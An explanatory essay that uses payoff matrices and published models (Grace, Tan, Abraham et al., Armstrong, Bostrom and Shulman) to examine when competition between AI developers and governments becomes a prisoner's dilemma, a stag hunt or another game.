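# How simple game-theoretic models of AI racing can mislead, and how to improve them

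## What a race model is, and the argument built on it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A race model uses it to describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a game in which the actors trade speed against safety and whoever is ahead has an advantage. The actors are usually governments, especially those of the United States and China, or the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Researchers use race models to work out when competition leads developers to neglect safety, and what might prevent that. Simpler versions also appear in newspapers and politics, where people use them to argue that nobody can risk slowing down, however dangerous the technology, because a rival would carry on.

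In all these small versions, two rivals each choose between racing and holding back, and both end up racing. Racing means developing as fast as possible. Holding back can mean pausing, which is stopping development for a time or for good, or pacing, which is developing no faster than safety measures advance.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

The players in a game are whoever makes the choices. A strategy is a player's full plan for what to do. If everyone chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, a strategy is just a move. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player values each outcome. They include everything the player cares about, including any concern for the other side.

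Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. Building lowers a country's payoff by 1. A country that builds alone can take 2 from the other. If both build, neither can take anything, and each loses 1. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff, and the second is Country 2's.

| | Country 2 refrains | Country 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
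| **Country 1 builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's move. If Country 2 refrains, Country 1 gets 0 by refraining and 1 by building, so it should build. If Country 2 builds, Country 1 gets −2 by refraining and −1 by building, so it should still build. A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other players do, and here building is dominant for both countries.

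A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this game, if both countries refrain, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by building. If only one builds, the other could raise its payoff from −2 to −1 by building too. If both build, a country that stopped would fall from −1 to −2. Mutual building is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both countries would prefer that neither built.

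This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant strategy is to defect, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In Tucker's story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

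The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the cost of building rises from 1 to 3, a country that builds alone gets −1 instead of 1, and two countries that both build get −3 each. Refraining is then the dominant strategy, so the arms race disappears even though the rest of the story is the same.

### Other games with the same four cells

Game theorists use standard letters for the four payoffs. In a race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. A player gets R if both hold back, P if both race, T (for temptation) if it races while the other holds back, and S (for sucker) if it holds back while the other races. The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game the players are in.

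| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race, and both prefer that to mutual restraint |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both hold back |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Some authors call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma. One change turns the weapons example into a stag hunt. Let any building programme, whoever runs it, carry a risk of an accident that costs each country 2 on average, and subtract 2 from every cell in which somebody builds:

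| | Country 2 refrains | Country 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **Country 1 builds** | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Country 1 now does best to refrain if Country 2 refrains (0 against −1) and to build if Country 2 builds (−3 against −4). No strategy is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one much better than the other. Country 1's best choice depends on what it expects Country 2 to do. If it thinks Country 2 will refrain with probability q, it can compare the expected payoffs of its two options, multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. Refraining yields −4(1 − q) and building yields −q − 3(1 − q), so refraining is better when q is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice was the same for every value of q.

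In chicken, two drivers head for each other. Each would rather swerve than crash, but would most like the other to swerve. In deadlock, both sides want the race, so neither regrets it. In harmony, the two sides need no agreement to cooperate.

Abraham and colleagues apply this framework to AI. Their players are two countries, and the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A. The other receives B, which is also positive because a country can adopt what its rival invented. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to get there first. If only one accelerates, the other gets there first with probability x,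 which is below one half. If either accelerates, each country loses c, which represents harms such as misuse, loss of control over the system, or a war between great powers. A country that accelerates alone therefore expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Depending on A, B, c and x, the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game with the payoff order of a stag hunt.

### The argument for racing

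The popular argument keeps only the prisoner's dilemma. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. There are two actors that matter.
2. Each makes one choice, to race or to hold back.
3. Racing is better for each, whatever the other does.
4. Neither can change the game.
5. So each should race.

*Ninguém freia sozinho* ("Nobody brakes alone"), a 2026 column in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, treats the big AI companies as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If all of them slowed down, the market would be safer and none would lose its position. If one slowed down while a competitor accelerated, it would lose customers, talent, capital and leadership, possibly for good. If all accelerated, all would run more risk but none would fall behind. The column concludes that "Accelerating is the dominant strategy" (in translation), however strongly an executive believes in the dangers. It then applies the same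 matrix to governments, arguing that the United States and China would both be safer if they regulated together, but that each fears regulating alone amounts to unilateral disarmament.

Premise 3 combines two claims, that racing beats holding back when the rival races (P > S) and that it also does when the rival holds back (T > R). Most of the familiar worries concern only the first. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, observes that every AI company may prefer a more cautious industry while none wants to be the only cautious one. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. For racing to be a dominant strategy, a company must also do better by racing when all its rivals have slowed down. The Exame columnist does assert this, arguing that whoever abandons prudence gains an immediate advantage and forces the others to abandon it too. But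 if the others follow, the defector soon drops from T to P, which is worse than R, so whether the brief advantage was worth having depends on how fast they follow.

The columnist also does not accept premise 4, and so does not reach step 5. The columnist argues that cooperation can last when the game repeats, the parties can observe one another, and the threat of punishment for cheating is credible. The column ends with proposals to create those conditions: liability for the harm a model causes, transparency that independent third parties can check, and narrow agreements between the major competitors on catastrophic capabilities such as biological weapons.

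### What the premises take for granted

The five steps depend on assumptions about the payoffs, what each side knows about its rival, the timing, the available moves, outside institutions, and the players themselves.

The simplest models have one prize and one winner. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September 2026 as he rejected calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The economist Jason Furman disagrees. He says in an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?* that there is no finish line, and that being slightly ahead may matter for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, while most users get by with much less than the best model. If he is right, the gap between winning and losing is smaller than the argument requires. He is wrong if AGI arrives suddenly and lets its owner shut out everyone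 else, and nobody has settled which will happen. The costs are as uncertain as the prize. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries bear the full cost c as soon as either accelerates, even when the cautious one gets to AGI first, and c is no higher when both accelerate than when one does. They list the assumption that c stays the same among those that future work could change. They also note that a reckless pace might cause small accidents, and that the resulting public backlash might wipe out the lead that the pace was meant to secure.

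A less visible assumption about payoffs is that a rival keeps its speed when you slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this for the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculates that the American advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers win back about half of that by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another. If American companies held back each new model for six months longer, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power, by contrast, would shrink the lead. The evidence on distillation is thin, and Anthropic, one of the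 American developers, says that its new defences have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If such defences hold, Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, and the assumption that a rival keeps its speed would be more accurate. Still, the argument directly challenges the size of S, the payoff behind the fear of holding back alone.

The simple argument also assumes that both sides know the same things. Abraham and colleagues state explicitly that their two countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and dangers, and that the only thing each doesn't know is what the other is choosing at that moment. Real developers can be wrong about how far ahead they are. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but, as the ChinaTalk author points out, American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months before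 that.

In a two-by-two matrix, each side chooses once, at the same time, and can't revise its choice. Real governments and companies revise their plans continually, and one may move after seeing what the other has done. The matrix also gives each side only two moves. It treats a full stop, a slower pace, longer testing before release and a limit on computing power all as "holding back", though even the two American policies in the ChinaTalk analysis have quite different effects. The players also can't talk, inspect, trade, threaten or sabotage.

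Premise 4 also excludes anyone outside the race who might change the payoffs. A common rule for all developers would change them, as the Financial Express writer argues, because a company that delayed a risky system would no longer give an advantage to competitors, who would have to delay too. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed the companies' call for a slowdown partly by suggesting that it was selfish, since they face enormous product liability if their systems enable a damaging cyberattack. That liability is a reason to think that courts have already lowered T, the payoff for racing while others hold back.

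Finally, premise 1 treats each side as a single, rational player that picks whatever serves it best. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their companies do. In September 2026 the United States did not look much like one player. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a joint slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The president called the danger a hoax, and Congress was divided. The race also involves more than two companies, and its outcome matters to more than two countries.

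### Three ways a model can mislead

Every model leaves things out, so these omissions don't make a simple model useless. An omission matters only if it changes the answer, which can happen in three ways.

A model can get the incentives wrong. The two weapons matrices differ only in an accident that lowers each country's payoff by 2. A modeler who omits the accident when the danger is real will find a dominant strategy that does not exist. Including it when there is no such danger produces a cooperative equilibrium that the real situation does not have.

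A model can also get every payoff right but leave out moves that the players have. Suppose the original weapons game, the prisoner's dilemma, had a third option, which is to refrain, watch the other side, and build only if it builds. If the watcher notices early enough to finish in time, building against it brings −1, because both countries then build, while restraint brings 0. Building is therefore no longer dominant, and it is an equilibrium for both countries to watch and get 0, even though the original four cells have not changed. Mutual building is still an equilibrium too. Adding moves does not always favour restraint, however, since a chance to sabotage the other side's programme may make matters worse.

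The remaining error is in how people use the result. An equilibrium is an outcome that is stable given certain payoffs, moves and beliefs. It is a forecast only if real decision-makers have those payoffs, see those moves and respond to them as the model assumes. If there are two equilibria, there must be a further reason to expect one over the other. An equilibrium is advice only if the payoffs reflect what the player ought to want and the model leaves out no better move. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, conflates forecast and advice. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. It predicts that states will race anyway, and argues that ignoring the danger is rational because everyone bears the danger but only the winner gains supremacy. Yet the article ends with a call to restructure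 the game, which would be pointless if the players could do nothing but race.

Past behaviour cannot confirm the forecast either. The Exame columnist takes three years of open letters and summits, followed by ever more product launches, as exactly what the matrix predicted. But companies in a stag hunt that did not trust one another would have left the same record. In a stag hunt, a company that is confident its rival will race has a reason to race too, so a leader who wrongly believes the game is a prisoner's dilemma can help to bring about the predicted race.

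## When the payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, and when they do not

Adding an accident that hurts both countries was enough to turn the weapons game into a stag hunt. Many AI researchers fear a much larger accident of this kind, in which an AI system escapes its makers' control and ruins everyone, no matter who built it. If such a disaster is likely enough, racing is a bad choice even for a country or company that cares only about itself.

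### From an arms race to a suicide race

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, written for the research group AI Impacts, reaches this conclusion by modifying an arms race. Her first version is much like the weapons game, except that a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. In her second version, if anyone builds, everyone loses everything they have, again worth 10. A builder now ends up with −11 and a player who refrains gets 0 or −10, so nobody should build, whatever the others do.

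Few people are that pessimistic about AI, as Grace says, so her third version makes destruction a coin toss. If the players survive, the original arms race resumes. The expected payoffs are:

| | Player 2 refrains | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Player 1 builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player who builds alone loses 1 for certain and has equal chances of losing or gaining another 10, for an expected payoff of −1. Each player does best by doing what the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. Grace says she made up the numbers. If the stakes stay the same but the chance of destruction changes, building is dominant below 45% and refraining is dominant above 90%.

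At the pessimistic end, restraint hardly needs an agreement. Grace compares this to how the whole world avoids eating sand. Almost nobody wants to eat it, so people only need to know what sand is. In a 2023 article for Time, she adds that somebody could always win a classic arms race, but the AI itself may win an AI race. She compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might run, and that it would be better to run first, and more carefully than Bob.

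### The threshold for a stable pause

A slightly more general model shows how likely the disaster has to be. If neither side builds advanced AI, both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a disaster with probability p, and both sides get D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and the other side gets L for losing. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first system matters: if it is safe, it prevents later disasters, and if it is not, nothing built later can help. The expected payoffs are:

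- race alone: (1 − p)W + pD
- both pause: 0
- both race: (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- pause alone: (1 − p)L + pD

Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by racing alone, which requires (1 − p)W + pD ≤ 0. Because D is negative, this is equivalent to p ≥ W/(W + |D|). The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, the payoffs on either side of the 10% threshold are:

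| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

L does not appear in the threshold, because a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares a world in which nobody builds with one in which it alone builds, and it loses in neither. People who argue for racing often emphasize how terrible it would be to lose, but the severity of a loss can't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

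The worse it is to lose, the more a side must trust its rival before pausing. At p = 20%, a side should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above 44%. If losing is five times worse (L = −5), that threshold rises to 71%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt, and that the wider the gap between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the less confidence each side needs in the other. That holds if the gap widens because disaster is more likely or worse. But making losing worse also widens the gap, from 1.8 to 3.4 in this example, and it raises the confidence each side needs.

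The assumption that only the first system matters also affects the result. Suppose both sides race, the winner's system is safe, and the loser finishes its own system anyway, which then causes a disaster with probability k. Joining the race then adds a second source of danger. With the original payoffs (L = −1), pausing is the better reply to a racing rival whenever k is above one ninth, or about 11%. If p and k are both 20%, mutual racing gives each side −3.24 while pausing alone still gives the pausing side −2.6, so pausing is dominant and the game is harmony. If p is only 5% and k is above 11%, the game is chicken, because each side wants to be the only one racing. The threshold for k also depends on L, and rises to 43% at L = −5.

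### When the rival is already racing

If only the first system matters, the size of the disaster does not affect how a side should respond to a rival that is certain to race, because racing and pausing then carry the same chance of the same disaster. In the table, racing against such a rival beats pausing by 0.95 at p = 5% and by 0.8 at p = 20%, and these gaps would be the same if D were −900 instead of −9.

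Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives this observation a formal model, and with it the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute article describes. Two states can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to do so pays an investment I and, if the system is safe, collects its value V. In the winner-takes-all case, the other state gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the disaster. Writing s for the chance that the system is safe:

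- deploying first brings sV − (1 − s)|D| − I
- being beaten brings −(1 − s)|D|

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and deploying first is better whenever V is above I/s. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − s)|D|)/s. The suicide region lies between these two values, where a state deploys even though its expected payoff is negative. If s = 0.8 and I = 1, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.5 when |D| = 9, and from 1.25 to 23.75 when |D| = 90. A worse disaster makes the region larger, and Tan concludes that even a catastrophic risk would not deter the race.

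The payoffs are much the same as Grace's, though the conclusion looks like the opposite. At V = 2, deploying first brings −1.2, being beaten brings −1.8, and if nobody deploys, both states get 0, which makes the game a stag hunt. Tan's states end up in its bad equilibrium because he takes the rival's acceleration as given. He acknowledges this when comparing his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, which he reads as describing the choice before a race begins. His model also leaves out much of the benefit of mutual waiting. He assumes that systems get safer the longer research goes on, but he compares leading with following at the same moment, so the extra safety both states would gain by waiting does not affect the decision.

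Tan's model becomes more worrying when each state thinks it is the more careful one, because the disaster terms no longer cancel. If a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, and the size of the disaster, |D|, is 9, then deploying first is worth an extra 0.9 to it. Tan calls this extra value the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. The runner on the ice reasons this way about Bob, and Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

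Grace has a reply to this too, which is that a careful developer can also make its rival's system safer. In one of her models, each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. She gives an example where the best choice is to put everything into safety, even though the conditions seem to favor racing. Unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts nothing into safety, the rival's victory would be somewhat worse than one's own, and full investment in safety cuts one's chance of winning from 50% to zero. But that investment also gets the rival halfway to a safe system, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace warns that these models probably aren't very good and that the answer changes with the parameters. Still, the example shows that Tan's cancellation depends on assuming that one side's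 caution does nothing for the other's safety.

### Slowing down when somebody will build it anyway

In the models so far, mutual restraint means that nobody builds. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, however, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and restraint means only a slower pace. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, but accelerating also causes a shared harm, c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

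For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep the slower pace | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Keep the slower pace alone | 3 | 1 |

Here the threshold does depend on L, the payoff for coming second. One country will lose even if both are careful, so the worse it is to come second, the greater the temptation to accelerate. The point that L makes no difference therefore applies to agreements to stop, but not to agreements to go slower.

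In both columns, accelerating is still the best reply to a country that accelerates, by a margin of 2. This is again because c cancels, since it is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If c is instead 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, each country gets only 2 from mutual acceleration, less than the 3 it would get by staying slow while the other accelerates. The game is then chicken, which the researchers otherwise regard as unrealistic for AGI.

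They also consider a race that takes place over many rounds. In each round there is some chance that nobody develops AGI, and then the countries collect interim returns, such as the income from ordinary AI products, and go on. If each country has to stick to one pace throughout, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

((1 − m)/m) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < G − F.

Here m is the chance that a round passes without AGI, G is the interim return to each country when both are careful, and F is the interim return to a country that accelerates alone. With c = 1 and m = 0.9, mutual caution can be stable if G exceeds F by a little over 0.11 a round, even though the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, the one-shot game allows cooperation, but repeated play rules it out if F exceeds G by more than 0.11. If moving fast makes money before AGI arrives, countries may cooperate less in a long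 race than in a single decision.

Countries that can react to each other have better prospects of cooperating. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger", in which both countries keep the slower pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma column (c = 1), a country earns 1 a round when both are careful, 0.8 when both accelerate, and 2 when it accelerates alone. If the chance of a round passing without AGI is 0.9, cooperating is worth 15 in the long run and cheating about 13.5. If that chance falls to 0.5, cooperating is worth 7 and cheating 7.4. The threat of punishment therefore deters cheating less as AGI gets closer. It also works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated.

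Several of the model's limitations that the RAND researchers list would also shift the threshold between the two games. Coming second might be better than coming first if the follower can easily learn from the leader. One country might gain more from winning than the other, or be better able to push the risks onto others. A bigger prize might come with a bigger danger. The model also fixes the chance that AGI arrives in each round, but that chance may rise with each round, or AGI may never arrive.

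### Leaders and laggards

The players so far have been evenly matched, but the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A racing state's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, while a system built by a state that paused never causes one. Pausing slows a state down, which makes it less likely to win, though it still can. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − g, where g is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe.

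If the rival pauses, a state should pause as well when

C ≥ (g × ℓ / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

where ℓ is its chance of losing if both pause, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. If the rival races, the corresponding condition for pausing is

C ≥ (0.85 × g × ℓ / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

With g = 1 and σ = 0.2, which are among the values the researchers plot, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

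| | Evenly matched (50% chance of winning) | Leader (80%) | Laggard (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 0.76 | Always | 1.81 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 2.16 | 0.27 | 4.06 |

The researchers identify four regions, which they call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, either both race or both pause, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. As C rises, two evenly matched states move from Preemption to Trust at 0.76, and from Trust to Safe Harmony at 2.16. The fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead and C is moderate. In the 80–20 example, it covers values of C from 0.27 to 1.81.

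When C = 1 and the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 35% and its payoff from 0.20 to 0.24. The leader's chance of winning falls from 80% to 65%, but it still gets a higher payoff from pausing (0.60) than from racing (0.53), because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to add to the danger. Neither would gain by switching alone. A promise from the leader to pause would not help, because the leader is already pausing. Ending the race requires changing the laggard's payoffs, by making the catastrophe look worse or defeat less bad.

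A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. For evenly matched states with σ = 0.1, cutting g from 1 to 0.7 makes mutual pausing stable at a cost of 0.81 instead of 1.59. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect, because cutting corners is then less certain to win the race. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one state always builds it eventually, even when both pause. σ therefore measures only how unpredictable the winner is, and their "moratorium" is closer to a safe race than to a lasting ban. They also treat each state as a single actor and the race as a single decision, and they list both among the model's limits.

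### Whose fears and hopes count

Every threshold above depends on the decision-makers' own estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, to the safety institutes that governments later set up, and to President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office, and they quote his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Opinion polls show that many Americans are worried about AI, but the public does not decide how fast it is developed.

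One unworried player is enough to start a race. Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 5%, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9. Racing is dominant for the second government. The first would like both to pause, but if it knows what its rival believes, it expects the rival to race and does better to race too, since its expected payoff is −1.8 if it races and −2.6 if it pauses. Mutual pausing is an equilibrium only if both governments think the danger is above the threshold. The same problem arises if both governments believe a reckless developer has a 20% chance of causing disaster, but each puts its own chance at only 5%.

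Decision-makers also differ in what they want. If somebody values winning as much as they fear disaster, W equals |D| and the threshold is 50%. Some people may feel this way even when the disaster is human extinction, because they see the prize as the chance to shape the whole future by their own values. Others may see a pause as a loss. Grace notes that people who expect advanced AI to bring very long lives may fear dying just before it arrives. If a mutual pause is worth −1 to such a person instead of 0, the threshold in the example doubles from 10% to 20%. In her Time article, she adds that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, while most other people have little reason to.

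States may also consider defeat as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it will build. But the example treats the chance that China will build as fixed. If American restraint reduced that chance below 10%, a government with the same values would do better to refrain. Katzke and Futerman also argue that both states would prefer mutual restraint, and Roussel and colleagues attribute the same view to Robin Young's 2025 paper *Who's Driving?*.

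Even if both sides agree on the danger, they may still end up in the stag hunt's racing equilibrium. Grace accepts that doing nothing in the hope that both sides will hold back may make no sense against an opponent known to be racing by mistake, but she thinks it is a good strategy when combined with communication. An agreement becomes possible once the threshold is passed, but a unilateral pause may still be unwise.

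### How much does the winner gain?

Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, think that the advantage of coming first is small and temporary. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but explained little about how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1. Competitors also copy more directly. Anthropic reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

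Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where a few producers have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads rest on factories and on manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and job moves. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build successively better ones, is a harder case for their argument. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this process, and think a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. If they are wrong about the slowdown, a four-month lead could be decisive. They concede that superintelligence might bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that deploying it before anyone can control it would be reckless.

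Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They argue that racing raises the risks of disaster and nuclear instability. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would protect against a rival's dominance at lower risk.

A small gap between winner and loser favours some kinds of restraint more than others. In the RAND model, the temptation to accelerate is proportional to A − B, so it shrinks with the gap. In the pause model, the threshold for a stable mutual pause depends on W, the winner's gain compared with a world in which nobody builds. Suppose AI's benefits spread so widely that the loser gets 0.8 and the winner 1. With D = −9, mutual pausing still becomes stable only at p = 10%. At p = 5%, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause,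 so the game is a kind of deadlock. Above the threshold, a narrow gap makes pausing much easier to justify. At p = 20%, a side needs only about 7% confidence that its rival will pause, instead of 44%.

If the winner's advantage is overwhelming, the danger is probably greater too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every military and every rival AI would most likely come from very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. A rival that saw it coming would also have a reason to attack before it was finished. They do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, but their argument implies that a model that raises W should also raise p. With D = −9, raising W from 1 to 3 moves the threshold from 10% to 25%. Whether that strengthens the case for racing depends on how much p rises as well.

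## What rivals know about each other's capability

In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states know which of them is ahead and by how much. Real developers often don't know this about their rivals, and may not even know how close they are to the goal themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, finds that the race is safest when no developer knows its own capability or its rivals'. This contradicts the natural expectation that better information would make developers more careful, since a government that overestimates its rival may rush for no reason. Albert Einstein, for example, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

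### How the model works

Each of n teams wants to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

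Dropping all precautions is therefore worth exactly one unit of capability. If µ is 0.1, the teams barely differ in capability, and the winner depends mainly on which team takes fewer precautions. If µ is 10, the more capable team nearly always wins, and skipping precautions helps it little.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

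Enmity, e, is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, so it depends on how bad a disaster is as well as on how hostile the rivals are. In the earlier pause model, where winning was worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, e is 2/10, or 0.2. If disaster were worth −99, e would be 0.02, even though the rivals liked each other no better. Roussel and colleagues present a disaster worse than losing as one of their additions to this model, but the model already included one whenever e was below 1. On the 2013 scale, their payoffs give an enmity of g/(1 + C), where g is the winner's advantage and C the cost of a catastrophe.

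### Three states of knowledge

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI is safe with probability s and a safe AI of one's own is worth e more than a rival's. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

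s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, s is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If e is 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

Now let each team know its own capability only. With two teams, a team of capability x wins if its rival is weaker, which has probability x/µ. A weak team knows that it will probably lose, so it rarely pays for its own recklessness, while a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would a strong team's. Weak teams therefore take fewer precautions. In equilibrium, safety is proportional to capability:

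s = x/(1 + e) for two teams, and s = x/(en − e + 1) for n teams,

again with a ceiling of 1. At µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the strongest possible team chooses 0.75, which is what every team chose when it knew nothing, and all weaker teams choose less. The stronger of two teams has a capability of 1 on average and so a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk 50%.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the second, written Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Undercutting is the better choice if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by undercutting, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. If the two teams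 are equally capable, Δ is zero and both choose zero safety.

Two examples with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 show how differently the same teams behave in the three cases:

| Risk of disaster | Capabilities 1.0 and 0.8 | Capabilities 1.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Each knows its own capability | 50% | 30% |
| Each knows both capabilities | 80% | 0% |

Full information is dangerous in a close race and harmless in a lopsided one. To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For two teams, their results simplify to:

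- no information: 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is at least 2e
- own capability only: 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) if it is higher
- both capabilities: e/µ − e²/(3µ²), if µ is at least e

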